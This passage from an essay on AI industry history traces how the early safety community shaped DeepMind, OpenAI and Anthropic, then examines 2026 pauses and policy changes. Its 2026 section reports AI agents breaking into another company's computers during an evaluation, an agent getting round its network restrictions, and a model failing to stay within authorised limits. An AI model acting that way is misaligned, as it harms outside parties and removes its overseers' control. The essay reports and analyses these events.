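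Comparing what happened with a world in which the two groups had never met is more difficult. Some of what followed would surely have happened anyway. Google hired neural network researchers and Baidu bid for them without any encouragement from the Institute. Hassabis had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel, which suggests he would not have given up after one missed introduction. Within two years Thiel considered the field too mainstream to be interesting, so DeepMind needed an eccentric investor for only a short time.

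That leaves a narrower claim, which is stronger than it first looks. OpenAI was largely a response to DeepMind, and Anthropic came out of OpenAI, so without DeepMind there might have been neither. Suppose there was a 30% chance that DeepMind would have failed without Thiel, and a 70% chance that nobody would have started OpenAI if it had. The introduction was then necessary for OpenAI with a probability of

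0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21.

If capable chatbots would have arrived two years later without either company, Yudkowsky's introduction brought them forward by about five months on average. Nobody knows the right figures, but even a fraction of five months is a lot for one introduction, and far more than the few days that OpenCog's programmers contributed in the earlier example of relative speeds.

The two-year figure is not absurd. According to the LessWrong review, DeepMind underestimated around 2019 how much language models would improve with size, and fell behind for a while. Google assumed that the public would not tolerate a chatbot that made things up, so it waited. OpenAI tried both scaling up language models and releasing a chatbot, which its larger competitors were reluctant to do. Amodei, who had been discussing AI risk with Karnofsky and Tallinn since 2011, led much of the work. He might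 well have gone into machine learning without them, and he certainly learned about scale elsewhere.

Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable, but the LessWrong reviewer disagrees. He notes that the United States made nuclear treaties with powers more hostile than present-day China, and that by Mallaby's own account Altman and Musk started the race for reasons unrelated to China. The objection is fair, but it shows only that this particular race was avoidable. Several companies with a profitable technology and similar talent would probably have competed eventually.

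Better evidence could narrow the disagreement. Letters from the other investors Hassabis approached in 2010 would help show whether DeepMind could have found money elsewhere. Google's internal plans from 2021 and 2022 would show when it meant to release a chatbot. To assess the effect on safety, researchers can compare these three companies with Meta and the Chinese developers, which have much weaker links to the early community. If the three devoted a larger share of their effort to safety, or gave up more revenue for it, that would support, but not prove, the view that the ties led them to take safety more seriously. A company might also do more about safety only because it was ahead and had more dangerous models.

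Safety research receives discouragingly little money compared with AI development. Tallinn estimated in April 2026 that the world was putting roughly a trillion dollars a year into AI infrastructure and training and less than one billion into safety research, though he warned that the two are hard to separate.

### Promises and pauses in 2026

The events of 2026 provide a test that was unavailable in 2012, because the companies' systems are now dangerous enough for caution to require real sacrifices. In February Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which since 2023 had committed it to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

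This counts against the view that a careful company can restrain itself. Anthropic had made the promise publicly and in advance, and it had more people from the early community around it than any other developer. It withdrew the promise for the case in which keeping it would have required the greatest sacrifice. Its defenders can answer that a pause by one company achieves little. Tallinn made a similar point in April, saying that a company that slows down alone leaves the race and the risk remains. But Anthropic's founders knew about competition in 2021, and it was part of their reason for starting the company.

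Two months later, Anthropic delayed the general release of Claude Mythos, its most capable model at the time, because of what the model could do. Tallinn called this the first serious counterexample to his belief that the companies would not regulate themselves, and hoped it would relieve the pressure on others. Asked whether he had helped bring it about, he said not directly, since Anthropic's board had grown, leaving each investor with less and less of a voice, and events moved too fast for him to follow from Estonia.

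In July Hassabis proposed an American-led standards body modeled on the one that polices stockbrokers, as Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports. Developers would at first voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release to be tested for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. If the tests proved effective, models would have to pass them to be sold in the United States. That requirement would bind careless companies as well as careful ones, which no agreement between friends could do. However, the tests would cover models about to go on sale, and a company can lose control of a model before then.

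OpenAI had just demonstrated this when, during a cyber evaluation that month, a large group of its agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. In September, after an agent in a training run got round its network restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

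These pauses are weak evidence for the value of early persuasion, even though OpenAI gave up far more than Wang or Goertzel did and shelving a finished product is a serious step. OpenAI stopped after its own software had attacked somebody, when its lawyers and customers would have wanted it to stop too, so a company whose founders had never heard of Yudkowsky might have done the same.

The employees' behaviour is more informative. In July over 1,100 people who work at AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, though they had salaries and often shares that depended on rapid progress. Most of the handful of researchers Muehlhauser was trying to reach in 2012 had no employer who would have cared what they signed. Signing a letter is still easier than resigning, and the early community deserves only part of the credit, since by then the models were alarming enough to worry people on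 their own.

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. The other two proposals need the agreement of competitors and states. Amodei still wants to keep building at a controlled pace, which is well short of the halt MIRI calls for. But he is asking for the kind of coordination that Yudkowsky thought hopeless when they met in 2013. Anthropic's revised policy makes that coordination more necessary, because the company no longer promises to stop if others do not.

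### What they say of their choices

Yudkowsky has described crying alone late at night after OpenAI's founding and thinking, "Oh, so this is what humanity will elect to do." He saw the founding as the moment when people could have shown more grace and did not.

In 2023 Altman said he lost the most sleep over the idea that launching ChatGPT might already have been "something really bad". The newsletter *AI #16* replied that if he had made a terrible mistake, it was more likely starting OpenAI and choosing its general path. That seems right, since ChatGPT was a product of that path and the other companies were close behind.

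Hassabis has not concluded that he should have stayed out of AI, but he told Mallaby that he was succeeding as an inventor of AI and failing as a steward of it. Five months after ChatGPT came out, he called the situation "wartime". In 2026 he told an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business that AGI was arriving in "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history, and asked for regulation quick enough to keep up.

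Tallinn has changed his mind the most. By April 2023 he thought his strategy of investing in careful companies had failed, and he was disappointed that Anthropic and the other companies he had funded had not signed the Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a six-month pause. He still considered Anthropic by far the most safety-conscious developer, but he was "not sure if anyone should be" doing its work. He wanted governments to limit how much computing power anyone could use to train AI.

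Three years later, Tallinn explained to Manifold why Hassabis's plan to build a lead and use it for safety had not worked. OpenAI appeared, followed by Anthropic, xAI and others, and the companies were too close to one another for any to have a lead to use. Tallinn had led the first investment in Anthropic. He remains on good terms with the companies' leaders but now puts more of his effort into creating public demand for rules. He said he does not think he can make a company do something it doesn't want to do.
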